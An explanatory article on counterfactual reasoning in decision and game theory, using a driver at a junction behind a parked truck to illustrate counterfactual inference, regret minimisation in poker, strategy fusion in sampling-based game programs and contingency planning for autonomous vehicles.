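If Ann and Bob both go because each expects the other to wait, they crash, and an insurer may ask what would have happened had Ann stopped. Before the crash, Ann faced a similar-sounding question, namely what would happen if she stopped. Writers on decisions and games use the word "counterfactual" for both questions, and also for questions about situations that never arise. At the junction with the parked truck, the three uses look like this:

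- A branch that is still open: the driver hasn't moved yet and asks what will happen if she proceeds. With a 10% chance that the hidden car goes, proceeding is worth −1.
- An alternative to an action already taken: the driver stopped, and then saw that the other car had waited. Had she proceeded, she would have got 10.
- A point that play never reaches: the driver always stops here, so the other driver never sees a car come out past the truck. One can still ask whether he would brake if he did.

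The value of the same action rose from −1 to 10 because the driver learned that the other car had waited. Stopping was still the right choice given what the driver knew at the time.

### Changing one thing and keeping the rest

If the hidden driver can't react, it is easy to work out what would have followed from a different action, because his move stays the same. It is harder when he can react, because his move might have changed too. For example, suppose the driver honked and proceeded, and the hidden driver waited. He might have gone if she hadn't honked.

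In the earlier example, the hidden driver hears the horn 90% of the time and then always waits. Assume also that he is inclined to go on 10% of mornings, and that on those mornings only hearing a horn stops him. The usual procedure, which comes from Judea Pearl, has three steps:

1. Infer the hidden circumstances from what happened. Either the hidden driver wasn't inclined to go (probability 0.9), or he was inclined and heard the horn (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09). The chance that he was inclined is therefore 0.09/0.99, or 9.1%.
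2. Change the action. The driver now keeps quiet, and his inclination stays the same.
3. Recompute. In silence he goes whenever he is inclined to, so there is a 9.1% chance that he would have gone.

A forecast made before the drive would have been 10%. His waiting is slight evidence that he wasn't inclined to go, which lowers the figure. If he had gone despite the horn, he must have been inclined to go, so he would certainly have gone in silence too.

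*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) applies the procedure to whole trajectories. It infers the hidden circumstances at every time step and uses them to build a new decision problem whose probabilities fit that episode. An analyst can then search that problem for a policy that would have done better.

### The same data, different answers

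The calculation assumed that the hidden driver's inclination was already settled before the horn sounded. Data on how often he goes can't confirm such an assumption. Suppose he goes half the time when the driver honks and half the time when she doesn't. This morning she honked, and he went. Here are three explanations of his behaviour:

| How the hidden driver decides | Goes after a honk | Goes after silence | "Had she not honked, he would have waited" |
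| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| His mood decides, and he ignores the horn | 50% | 50% | Certainly false |
| On half of mornings he goes only if someone honks, and on the rest only if nobody does | 50% | 50% | Certainly true |
| He tosses one coin if he hears a honk and a different coin if he doesn't | 50% | 50% | 50% likely |

A million mornings of records would look the same under all three, because each morning shows what he did after a honk or after silence, but never both.

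*Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments* (Armstrong, 2018) defines this precisely. Two environments are *equivalent* if an agent could never tell them apart, whatever it did. For a stricter test, Armstrong imagines several agents sharing an environment, where any two that take the same action in the same state on the same turn get the same result. Two environments are *counterfactually equivalent* if even these agents couldn't tell them apart by comparing what they saw.

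The three explanations fail the stricter test. Suppose one driver honks and another keeps quiet on the same morning, with the same hidden driver in the same mood. They see him do the same thing if he ignores the horn, and opposite things if he is contrary. If he tosses a separate coin for each of them, all four combinations of what they see are equally common.

Armstrong also proves that any POMDP, over a fixed number of turns, is counterfactually equivalent to one in which chance affects only the hidden starting state. To find out what would have happened, one works out which starting states fit the actual events and replays each with the other action. The general construction is too large to be practical, with about 488 million states in an example where eight are enough.

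A POMDP that lists its hidden states does have definite counterfactuals under Armstrong's definition, because he assumes that chance settles the result of each action separately. That assumption corresponds to the two coins, and the observed frequencies support it no better than the alternatives. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019) points out that several causal models can agree on the effects of every action and still imply different alternative trajectories. It gets a single answer by assuming the "Gumbel-max" causal model, which many later researchers adopted.

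Sometimes the data almost determine the answer without any such assumption. When the horn cuts the chance of going from 10% to 1%, the hidden driver would go without a honk on 10% of mornings and would wait after a honk on 99%, so both are true on 9% to 10% of mornings. If he waited after a honk, the chance that he would have gone without one is therefore between 0.09/0.99 and 0.10/0.99, or 9.1% to 10.1%, under every causal model. In the 50–50 case, the same reasoning gives a range from 0 to 100%.

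Lally and colleagues compute ranges like these for whole decision problems and narrow them with two assumptions. Under counterfactual stability, the outcome stays the same unless changing the action makes some other outcome relatively more likely. Under counterfactual monotonicity, observing an outcome can't lower its probability under the alternative action, and can't raise the probability of an outcome that could have happened but didn't. In one small example, these assumptions narrowed the range for a probability from 0–100% to exactly 40%, while the Gumbel-max model gave 35%.

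In the 50–50 case, the horn makes neither outcome more likely, so stability implies that the hidden driver would have gone anyway. This is a sensible guess about most drivers, but it assumes that he isn't contrary.

The probabilities may also be uncertain if they are estimated from limited data. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) allow for both problems in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*. They look for the fewest changes of action that would have led to a good enough expected result under every model compatible with the data. An analyst using a single estimated model might conclude that a different dose would have saved a sepsis patient, even though other models that fit the records equally well imply that it wouldn't have.

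### Why blame needs more than choice does

A driver who is deciding whether to honk can ignore all this. To compare the expected utilities of honking and staying silent, she needs to know how often the other car goes after each. She doesn't need to know what the other driver would do in both cases on the same morning. Under all three explanations, honking doesn't change the odds that the other car goes and lowers her expected utility by 1, so she shouldn't honk.

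An agent can therefore choose very well and still not know what would have happened if it had acted differently. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that an agent that does well on a suitable range of prediction tasks, in an environment it can fully observe, must have roughly correct estimates of what each action leads to. But even perfect knowledge of those effects doesn't determine what a different action would have led to on a particular occasion.

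Regret and blame depend on what would have happened on the particular occasion. Suppose the driver honks, proceeds and crashes, which is worth −101. If the other driver ignores horns, silence would have led to the same crash at −100, so she can regret only the 1 she lost by honking. If he is contrary, silence would have been worth 10, so the horn caused the crash and left her 111 worse off. To decide between these cases, a court would need evidence about the other driver, such as his testimony that the horn made him accelerate, because statistics about horns can't distinguish them.

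When several agents contribute to an outcome, their responsibility can come in degrees. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a degree of 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the agent's action decisive. In a vote that passes 6–5, each member of the majority has degree 1. In a vote that passes 11–0, five others would have to switch before any one voter's choice became decisive, so each has degree 1/6.

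*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) proposes a definition of a cause for groups whose members act over many steps without seeing everything. In *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023), an agent's degree of responsibility depends on the size of such a cause and how much of it the agent contributed. Both approaches require a causal model, so an agent's degree of responsibility may depend on assumptions that the data can't test.

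### Points that play never reaches

A policy covers even the information sets that will never arise if everyone follows their policies, so attributing a policy to an agent means making claims about what it would do at those information sets. Stalnaker (2016), in *Knowledge, belief and counterfactual reasoning in games*, reports that this sometimes puzzles game theorists, because they have to consider what would happen if something the players know to be true were false.

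These claims matter because they can explain what the players do. Suppose the hidden driver has the same payoffs as the first driver and can see a car come out in time to brake. His policy is to go whatever he sees. The first driver's best response is to stop, which gives her 2 and him 10. This is a Nash equilibrium, and because she stops, nobody tests whether he would cause a crash. But if she did come out, going would give him −100 and braking would give him 2. Most theorists reject the equilibrium because his policy includes an action he would have no reason to take.

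Backward induction avoids this by solving the last choice first and working back to the start. If a car comes out, the hidden driver brakes. The first driver can predict this, so she proceeds and gets 10.

The method needs an addition when a player can't see exactly what has happened. Suppose the hidden driver sees a bonnet appear but can't tell whether the car is creeping or accelerating. If he was certain beforehand the other driver would stop, he would have to divide zero by zero to apply Bayes's rule.

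Reinhard Selten's solution, published in 1975, was to treat every action as a possible mistake with a small probability. Suppose the first driver creeps by mistake with probability ε and accelerates by mistake with probability ε². On seeing the bonnet, the hidden driver should believe that the car is creeping with probability

ε / (ε + ε²)

This is 99% if ε is 0.01 and approaches 100% as ε shrinks to zero. In a *sequential equilibrium*, which David Kreps and Robert Wilson defined in 1982, beliefs must be the limit of a process like this one, and every player's policy must be best at every information set given those beliefs.

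This always supplies a belief, but the belief depends on which mistakes are more likely. If accelerating is always three times as likely a mistake as creeping, the probability of creeping is 25%. Sequential equilibrium doesn't specify how likely each mistake is, so the hidden driver may believe anything about the bonnet.

### Does common knowledge of rationality imply backward induction?

Even when players see every move, they may disagree about what a surprising move means. In this short game, Ann and Bob always receive the same payoff:

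| Turn | Player | If the player stops | If the player continues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Ann | 2 each | Bob moves |
| 2 | Bob | 1 each | Ann moves again |
| 3 | Ann | 0 each | 3 each |

By backward induction, Ann continues on turn 3 because 3 is more than 0. Bob therefore continues on turn 2, and Ann continues on turn 1, so both get 3.

Robert Aumann proved in 1995 that common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward induction result in games of this type, where players move one at a time, see every move and are never indifferent between outcomes. His players are rational at every point, including points that play never reaches. Bob knows that Ann would continue on turn 3, and he still knows this when he considers what to do on turn 2. He would therefore continue, and since Ann knows this, she continues on turn 1.

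Stalnaker disagreed. Suppose Ann will stop on turn 1 and they both know it. If Bob found himself on turn 2, he would learn that something he had been certain of was false. He might decide that Ann isn't rational, expect her to stop on turn 3 and leave them with nothing, and stop at once to secure 1. Ann knows that he would react this way, so she is right to take 2 on turn 1. They miss out on 3 even though both are rational and both know it.

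Halpern showed in 2001 that both results are correct, because Aumann and Stalnaker interpret "if Bob's turn came" differently. In Aumann's interpretation, supposing that turn 2 arrives doesn't change what Bob believes about Ann's later choice, while in Stalnaker's it can.

Stalnaker's interpretation is closer to how people learn, since Bob has to explain Ann's unexpected move somehow. But Ann gave up a certain 2, which makes sense only if she hopes for 3, and that explains her move better than irrationality does. Pierpaolo Battigalli and Marciano Siniscalchi showed in 2002 that backward induction's outcome does follow if players assume that others are rational as long as some rational explanation fits their moves, and expect each other to reason this way. The disagreement is therefore about how to revise beliefs after a surprise, which common knowledge of rationality doesn't settle.

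### When a position's value depends on other branches

In chess, the value of a position depends only on what can happen next. With hidden information it can also depend on branches that the players didn't take, as a small version of poker shows. Ann and Bob each put 1 in the pot, and Ann receives a strong or a weak card with equal probability. She can fold or bet 1 more. If she bets, Bob, who can't see her card, can fold or call by adding 1 himself. These are Ann's payoffs, and Bob's are the opposite:

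| Ann's card | Ann folds | Ann bets, Bob folds | Ann bets, Bob calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Weak | −1 | 1 | −2 |

If Ann bets every card, Bob breaks even on average by calling, which is better than losing 1 by folding. If she folds all her weak cards, calling always loses 2. Bob faces the same bet and payoffs in both cases, but his better choice depends on whether Ann would have folded a weak card, in a branch where he never gets to act. Ian Frank and David Basin called this dependence *non-locality* in 1998.

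In equilibrium, Ann bets every strong card and a third of her weak ones, and Bob calls two-thirds of the time. If folding cost Ann nothing, Bob would call only a third of the time, even though the payoffs after a bet would be the same. This is because Ann is willing to bet some weak cards and fold others only if betting and folding are worth the same to her, and betting a weak card is worth 1 − 3c when Bob calls with probability c.

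*Understanding the Success of Perfect Information Monte Carlo Sampling*, by Long, Sturtevant and colleagues, examines programs that ignore this. Such a program deals the hidden cards at random many times, solves each deal as if all the cards were visible, and averages the results. It also makes the error of strategy fusion, planning as if it could act differently in situations it can't tell apart.

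In one example, a player must guess which of two situations is real. The opponent could have won immediately in one of them, so the player can infer that the other is real because the game is still going. The sampling program would guess at random.

These errors can still do little harm. Long and colleagues tested a sampling program on 3,000 undecided endgames of Skat, a German card game, with three tricks left to play. It lost 0.42 tournament points per deal compared with near-optimal play. Only about 15% of games are still undecided at that stage, so the loss comes to about 11 points over a tournament of 180 deals, where the standard deviation is 778. The test covers only the end of the game, and errors may lose more points earlier.

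### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Because of non-locality, a program can't solve such a game one position at a time. *Counterfactual regret minimisation*, or CFR, which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues published in 2007, improves both players' whole strategies together over many rounds. In each round, it calculates a counterfactual value for every action a at every information set I:

v(I, a) = Σ P₋(h) × u(h, a), summed over all histories h in I.

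- h is a sequence of events that puts the player in I. When Bob faces a bet, there are two: Ann bet a strong card, or she bet a weak one.
- P₋(h) is the probability that chance and the opponent do their part in h. It leaves out the probability of the player's own earlier moves.
- u(h, a) is the player's expected payoff for taking action a after h, if everyone then follows their current strategy.

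The regret for an action is its counterfactual value minus the average value of the player's current strategy at I. The program adds up each action's regret over the rounds. If R(a) is the total so far and R⁺(a) is the same total with negative numbers replaced by zero, the player's next strategy is

P(a) = R⁺(a) / Σ R⁺(b), summed over all actions b at I.

If no total is positive, the player chooses every action equally often.

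Suppose Ann and Bob both start by choosing each action half the time. Ann gets a weak card with probability 0.5. Betting with it is worth 0.5 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2)) = −0.25, and folding is worth 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5. Her current strategy is worth the average, −0.375, so her regret is 0.125 for betting and −0.125 for folding. In the second round she bets every weak card.

For Bob, each of the two histories has probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Calling is worth 0.25 × (−2) + 0.25 × 2 = 0 and folding is worth −0.5, so in the second round he always calls. That makes Ann's weak bets much worse:

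| Ann with a weak card | Bet | Fold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regret in round 1 | 0.125 | −0.125 |
| Value in round 2 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Regret in round 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Total regret | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Probability in round 3 | 25% | 75% |

The strategies keep changing, but in a two-player zero-sum game their averages over all rounds approach a Nash equilibrium. Here, Ann's average strategy approaches betting with a third of her weak cards, and Bob's approaches calling two-thirds of the time.

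The word "counterfactual" refers to the player's own probability, which P₋(h) leaves out. The program values each information set as if the player had done everything possible to reach it. Suppose Bob first had to decide whether to join the game, and joined only once in a hundred rounds. If the program included that 1%, it would give his decisions about calling very little weight. He might then keep avoiding the game only because he hadn't learned to play it well.

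CFR therefore deals with points that a player rarely or never reaches. It needs only the probabilities in the game's rules and the players' strategies, and it avoids the uncertainty about the contrary driver, because it doesn't calculate what would have happened in a particular past hand.

### What current programs achieve

Full-sized poker is far too large for CFR to solve directly. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) reports that two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has a game tree of more than 10¹⁶⁴ nodes. Programs therefore treat similar hands as identical, or solve only the part of the game around the current decision. Libratus, which beat leading professionals in 2017, used over 15 million core-hours of computing.

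A newer program, GTO Wizard AI, combines equilibrium-finding with neural networks and calculates its strategy during play. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2022 the program beat Slumbot, a former computer poker champion, by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands. (A big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets that start a hand.) Strong professionals usually win about 5 big blinds per 100 hands.

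Provost and colleagues also had language models play 5,000 hands each against GTO Wizard AI. The best, GPT-5.3, lost 16 big blinds per 100 hands, while the much older GPT-4 lost 136. These figures may overstate how well the language models play. The models vary their play too little, which lets an observant opponent guess their cards, but GTO Wizard AI doesn't exploit this because it doesn't adapt to its opponents.

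By May 2026, Li and colleagues had reduced GPT-5.5's loss to the same program from 13.2 big blinds per 100 hands to 5.7 by giving it expert players' advice matched to each situation.

Language models can also help CFR instead of replacing it. In *Abstraction Agent*, Li and Huang (2026) asked a language model to suggest features for grouping similar poker hands, then used CFR to find the strategy. In two endgames, exploitability (the average amount a perfect opponent would gain) was up to 62% lower than with grouping by expected strength.

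In Fog of War chess, players see only the squares their pieces can move to. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) describes Obscuro, a program that beat the top-ranked human 16 games to 4. Obscuro keeps a list of every position consistent with its observations, usually no more than a million, and samples a few hundred of them. It then builds a small game tree and solves it with a fast version of counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), adding to the tree as it goes.

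Obscuro could have to consider 10¹⁸ positions to account for everything the players might think about each other's knowledge. It therefore drops a position from the tree if it can infer that the opponent can infer that Obscuro has ruled the position out. Zhang and Sandholm acknowledge that this can remove positions that matter, though it often works in practice. They also found that Obscuro was stronger when they limited how much it randomised, scoring 70% against a version that randomised more freely.

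Stratego has much more hidden information than Texas hold'em. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ possible ways, compared with 1,326 possible hands in hold'em. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues built a Stratego program called Ataraxos (*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, 2025). In 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most successful human player in the game's history, it won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Niemeijer could study its play between games, while Ataraxos couldn't adapt to him.

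Ataraxos, which doesn't use CFR, learned by playing against itself, and its training cost a few thousand dollars. It made large changes to its strategy early in training and smaller ones later, which kept the strategy from cycling. Sokota and colleagues stress that the value of a move still depends on what each player would have done in other situations, because this affects what their actual moves reveal. A second network therefore learns from the program's own games to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. During a game, Ataraxos samples likely arrangements of those pieces, plays out its candidate moves against each, and adjusts its strategy before choosing a move.

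An even simpler method worked for Generals.io, a real-time strategy game in which players can't see the whole map. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a network by having it play against itself for seven days on four graphics processors, with winning or losing as the only feedback. It beat the two strongest human players, one by 189 games to 67 and the other by 32 to 18.

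## Making one plan for cases that cannot be told apart

A Stratego program has to choose one move to play against every arrangement of hidden pieces that fits what it has seen. The driver behind the parked truck has the same problem, but with only two cases.

The *same-information constraint* requires a plan to prescribe the same action in all situations the agent can't tell apart. Arjonilla, Saffidine and Cazenave (2024), in *Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning*, write it as a condition on the policy π. For any two histories h and h′ in the same information set,

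π(· | h) = π(· | h′)

The dot stands for any action. A policy may randomise, but it must give each action the same probability after both histories.

Suppose the driver ignores the constraint, works out the best action for each case separately, and averages the results. She gets 10 by proceeding if the other car waits and 2 by stopping if it goes, so the average is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2. None of her plans achieves that, since proceeding averages −1, stopping gives 2, and choosing between them at random averages something in between. The 9.2 is still a useful upper limit, because it is what she would average if she could see the side road clearly.

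### Strategy fusion

The sampling programs that play card games work in roughly this way, solving each random deal as if all the cards were visible. But at the junction, such a program would choose correctly, because it keeps the driver's first move the same in every sample.

Like the QMDP shortcut, the program wrongly assumes that all uncertainty will be gone by the second move. If the driver can also sit still for a second with the windows closed, for a penalty of 0.1, the program assigns that option a value of 9.1. A second later nothing has changed, so the program produces the same result, and the driver would wait indefinitely.

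Frank and Basin called this error strategy fusion. Long and colleagues illustrate it with a small game in which a player doesn't know which of two worlds is real. The player can go right, which always wins, or go left and then choose between a and b. With 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the payoffs are:

| | World 1 | World 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 1 | 1 |
| Left, then a | 1 | −1 |
| Left, then b | −1 | 1 |

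In both worlds, a sampling program finds a winning move after going left, so it rates left and right equally and may choose either. But a player who goes left has to guess between a and b. If the worlds are equally likely, going left is worth 0 on average.

The error changes the program's choice only because going right is a safe alternative. If going right always lost, the program would correctly go left, though it would still overestimate its chances.

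Strategy fusion can also make a program too pessimistic, because the program treats its opponent as able to see everything as well. In an example from Arjonilla and colleagues, a player can leave the game and lose 0.6 points, or play a round of rock-paper-scissors for 1 point. The opponent moves second but can't see the first player's choice, so playing is worth 0 on average. A sampling program solves each case as if the opponent could see the choice, calculates that it would always lose 1 point, and leaves.

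### The value of information

The value of an observation is how much it raises the value of the best plan. For the driver, a clear view is worth 9.2 − 2 = 7.2, and listening for an engine is worth 5.72 − 2 = 3.72. She should choose either one if she has to give up less than that amount for it.

A program that solves each case separately puts no value on looking first, since nothing is hidden in the cases it solves. A planner that fixes all its actions in advance makes the same mistake for the opposite reason, because it can't use what it sees. Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes*, give an example with two doors, one of which is locked at random. The goal is 10 steps away through either door, and trying the locked one first adds 8 steps. A detour of 2 steps takes the agent past a switch that shows which door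 is locked. Each way of planning gives a different estimate of the average number of steps:

| How the planner reasons | Go straight to a door | Check the switch first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solves each case separately | 10 | 12 |
| Fixes all its actions in advance | 14 | 16 |
| Lets later actions depend on the switch | 14 | 12 |

Only the last planner checks the switch, and it has the right numbers.

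Free information normally can't hurt an agent choosing alone, because the agent can ignore it, although the evidential theorist who would pay to keep a friend quiet is an exception. Information can hurt an agent when another agent knows that the first will have it. Suppose both drivers at the junction have the same payoffs, and the hidden driver knows that the first driver will see his move before she makes hers. He can go, knowing that she will stop and get 2. If he knew that she couldn't see him, he might wait and let her get 10.

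### When the shortcut still works

Some sampling programs play very well in spite of strategy fusion. Long and colleagues describe Matthew Ginsberg's bridge program GIB, which appeared in 1998 and got most of its strength from sampling. By 2001 it was reputedly the best bridge program in the world and about as good as human experts. To find out why the method works in some games, they looked at three properties:

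- Leaf correlation is the probability that the last choice in a game makes no difference to who wins.
- Bias is how strongly the endings favour one player.
- The disambiguation factor is how quickly play reveals hidden information, and so how fast a player's information sets shrink.

They generated 10,000 artificial games for each combination of values of these properties. Every game had eight moves, with two choices at each, and each player had eight possible sets of private information. A sampling program and a player that moved at random each played against an equilibrium strategy.

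Sampling did worst when leaf correlation was low, that is, when the last move usually decided the game. A program that assumes it will get that move right will treat its earlier moves as unimportant. Bias mattered less. When play revealed almost nothing, sampling and random play both lost little, because luck decided most of the games. As play revealed more, random play quickly got worse and sampling did much better than it. Sampling was nearly perfect when play revealed almost everything.

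Long and colleagues then measured the same properties in real card games. In Skat and Hearts, leaf correlation was between 0.8 and almost 1, and each card played revealed a lot about the rest. In artificial games with properties similar to Skat's, sampling lost only about 0.1 points per game to the equilibrium strategy, on a scale from −1 to 1, and did about 0.4 points better than random play. These results only predict how sampling would do in Skat, but the prediction fits the small losses they found in real Skat endgames.

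Kuhn poker is very different. Its leaf correlation is 0.5, and the players learn nothing about each other's cards until the end. The table gives average winnings in bets per game:

| | Moves first | Moves second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equilibrium play against itself | −0.056 | 0.056 |
| Sampling against equilibrium play | −0.056 | 0.056 |
| Sampling against its best response | −0.083 | −0.166 |
| Random play against its best response | −0.417 | −0.500 |

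The sampling program does as well as any player could against an equilibrium opponent. But an opponent who knows how it plays can turn the program's small profit as second player into a loss three times as large. The tests on artificial games used only an equilibrium opponent, so they may understate how much sampling would lose to an opponent who studied it.

### Searching over information sets

*Information set Monte Carlo tree search* avoids some of these errors by combining the samples earlier. An ordinary sampling program builds a separate search tree for each deal, whereas the program in *Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Cowling, Powley and Whitehouse, 2012) builds one tree whose nodes are information sets. On each pass, it deals the hidden cards at random, plays a game through the tree, and adds the result to a shared record for each move. A move gets a good record only if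 it does well on average across the deals, so the program can't favour different moves in deals that look the same. It also avoids searching the same positions again for each deal.

Cowling and colleagues compared this method with ordinary sampling in three games. It did better at *Lord of the Rings: The Confrontation*, a board game similar to Stratego, because the time it saved allowed a deeper search. It also did better at a version of noughts and crosses in which players need four in a row and can't see each other's pieces, a game where strategy fusion is especially damaging. The two methods did about equally well at the Chinese card game Dou Di Zhu, where neither advantage helped much and the shared tree had far more branches at each step.

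Cowling and colleagues' program treats all hidden possibilities as equally likely, whatever the opponent has done. They think this does little harm in these games, because players rarely learn much from each other's moves. In a simplified Dou Di Zhu, even a perfect model of the opponent had helped only slightly. They accept that it would be a serious weakness in poker.

Arjonilla and colleagues keep the assumption that everything is visible but apply it only after the next few moves. Their program treats those moves as a game with hidden information, obeying the same-information constraint throughout, and then evaluates the resulting positions as if nothing were hidden. If it treats only one move this way, the method is ordinary sampling. They prove that including more moves never adds information sets at which the plan breaks the constraint. In a game of limited length, including enough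 moves eliminates every violation.

The program played a small 4×4 version of Fog of War chess against an ordinary sampling program that had one second of computing time. With 100 seconds, it won 45% of games at a depth of one, 65% at two and 80% at three, so extra time was not enough without extra depth. Greater depth didn't help in Battleship or a simple card game, where both players see most of what happens.

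The chess result may exaggerate the damage from strategy fusion. Both programs evaluated positions by playing random moves to the end, and random moves aren't tailored to the hidden pieces. Some of the improvement may have come from looking further ahead.

### Creeping forward

The driver can do better than stopping. She can creep forward until she sees past the truck, then proceed if the other car is waiting and stop if it is going. Creeping takes time, so it is worth 7 instead of 10 if the other car waits. It also leaves her sticking out into the road if the other car goes, so it is worth 1 instead of 2.

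| | Other car waits | Other car goes | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driver proceeds | 10 | −100 | −1 |
| Driver stops | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Driver creeps, then decides | 7 | 1 | 6.4 |

This is a contingency plan, with a shared first part and separate continuations that depend on what the driver later observes. It obeys the same-information constraint because she creeps in both cases, and by the time her actions differ she can tell which case is real. Creeping is also better than listening from behind the truck, which is worth 5.72. Of the three options in the table, creeping is best whenever the chance that the other car goes is between 2.9% and 83%.

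Most of the value of creeping forward comes from what the driver will see. If fog still hid the other car, stopping at the new position would be worth 1 whatever the other car did. Carrying on would be worth 7 if the other car waited and −100 if it went, or −3.7 on average. She would therefore do best to stop, which is worth less than staying where she was. With a clear view, she could carry on only when the other car waits, for an average of 6.4, so the view is worth 5.4.

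A planner that never expects to learn anything would value creeping at 1 and stay put. A sampling program would correctly value creeping at 6.4, but would still prefer to sit with the windows closed, which it would value at 9.1.

### Contingency games

On a real road, the planner has to work out how fast to creep and how the other person will react. *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction* (Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2023) combines contingency plans with game theory to do this. In its main example, a self-driving car approaches a pedestrian in the middle of the road who may carry on to the right or turn back to the left. The car has to pass behind the pedestrian, so it needs to steer left if the pedestrian carries on and right if the pedestrian turns back.

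The planner works out one trajectory for the car and one for the pedestrian under each possible intent θ. It chooses the car's trajectories to minimise the expected cost

Σ b(θ) J(r_θ, h_θ), summed over all intents θ,

subject to the constraint that

u_θ(t) = u_θ′(t) for all intents θ and θ′ and every time step t before t_b.

- b(θ) is the probability that the pedestrian has intent θ.
- r_θ and h_θ are the trajectories of the car and the pedestrian if that is the intent.
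- J is the car's cost for such a pair, which covers things like slow progress and hard braking.
- u_θ(t) is what the car does with its steering and speed at step t.
- t_b is the *branching time*, when the planner expects to know the intent.

The second line is the same-information constraint. Before t_b the car can't tell the intents apart, so it must act the same way for all of them. The planner also rules out collisions in every branch.

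In each branch, h_θ is the pedestrian's best response to r_θ, so a pedestrian who wants to go left may hurry or hold back depending on what the car does. The solution is a kind of Nash equilibrium between the car and all possible pedestrians, though the solver guarantees only that small changes to a trajectory wouldn't improve it.

The branching time makes a large difference. If t_b is the first step, the constraint disappears and the car has a separate plan for each intent from the start. It can carry out only one, so it usually picks the plan for the more likely intent. If the intents are equally likely, it has a 50% chance of being on a collision course. If t_b is the last step, the car expects never to learn the intent, so it needs a single path that is safe in both cases. Both sides of the road then seem blocked, so it brakes hard. With a branching time in between, it can slow down a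 little and keep both options open. These three behaviors correspond to proceeding, stopping and creeping at the junction.

Peters and colleagues simulated this encounter and another in which a car overtakes on a motorway without knowing whether the vehicle ahead will change lanes. They used 70 starting positions, both intents, and five levels of randomness in how people moved. Every 0.2 seconds, the car made a new plan for the next five seconds. Planners that relied on a single prediction failed much more often than the others, which each failed less than 1% of the time. Of these, contingency games met the car's objectives better than planning as if the uncertainty would never end.

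That advantage depended on a good estimate of the branching time. A planner that always assumed it would know the intent one step later did worse than one that estimated the time from the situation. A planner given the true branching time did better still, though no real car could have that information.

The simulated people followed the same game model as the planner, and their true intent was always on its list. Real pedestrians may do something that isn't on the list, and the failure rate could then be much higher.

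### When the uncertainty ends

The model assumes that the car goes from ignorance to certainty in a single step, although evidence actually builds up gradually. To estimate t_b, Peters and colleagues suppose that the pedestrian follows each predicted path exactly, and calculate how long the car's uncertainty would take to fall below a fixed threshold. With two intents, the car reaches that threshold when it is about 96% sure of one of them.

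Whether 96% is enough depends on the payoffs. At the junction, a 4% chance that the other car goes is below the break-even point of 7.3%, so ignoring it does not change the driver's choice between proceeding and stopping. If the payoff for a crash were −300, the break-even point would be 2.6%, and ignoring the 4% would lead her to proceed when she should stop. Peters and colleagues reduce this problem by updating the probabilities properly before each new plan.

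Waiting for enough evidence may also take too long. Bouzidi, Derajic and colleagues (2025), in *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC*, describe a car at a busy intersection that needed 1.7 seconds to be sure enough of what the others would do. One of its continuations required it to speed up and the other to slow down, and it could guarantee that both would remain possible for only 0.9 seconds. Their planner calculates this time limit and, if it is too short, looks for a more cautious continuation that leaves more time to decide.

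They tested several planners on 100 simulated attempts to merge into traffic:

| Planner | Merged | Gave up | Collided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plans for the most likely prediction | 87% | 7% | 6% |
| Makes one plan that fits four predictions | 87% | 13% | 0% |
| Branches, but ignores the limit on waiting | 94% | 6% | 0% |
| Branches and respects the limit | 96% | 4% | 0% |

The first two planners succeeded equally often but failed in different ways, one by taking too much risk and the other by giving up. Branching reduced both kinds of failure. The limit on waiting made a difference of only two merges, which could be chance, although the car couldn't get through the busy intersection without the limit.

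Several people's intentions may become clear at different times. If the plan can branch only once, the planner must either commit before all the intentions are clear or ignore those that already are. Lechardoy, de las Heras Molins and colleagues (2026), in *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games*, let the plan branch more than once. For example, a car facing two pedestrians who may each go left or right has four cases to plan for. It acts the same way in all four until the first pedestrian's intention should be clear. The plan then splits into two branches, each covering two cases, and each branch splits again when the second pedestrian's intention should be clear.

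Lechardoy and colleagues ran 100 simulations in which the second pedestrian started moving later than the first. The robot got past both pedestrians safely in 94 runs when its plan had several branching times, and in 66 when it had only one, as in the older method. Both methods succeeded in 62 runs, so the older method worked in four runs where the new one failed. In those 62 runs, the new method had 15% lower penalty scores and moved the robot more smoothly.

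The new planner was also faster, averaging 0.46 seconds of computing time per step compared with 1.72. But each step in the simulation represented only 0.2 seconds, so the planner was still too slow to control a real robot at that rate. With four uncertain vehicles and 16 cases, it typically took 2.14 seconds. Bouzidi and colleagues' planner took about 0.06 seconds in the merging tests, partly because it doesn't calculate how the other drivers would respond to its plan.

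In their review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write the same-information constraint in a form that covers all these planners. For each pair of branches, the vehicle must take the same actions in both until the time when it can first tell them apart. They warn that fixing this time in advance can make a vehicle too cautious or too slow to react.

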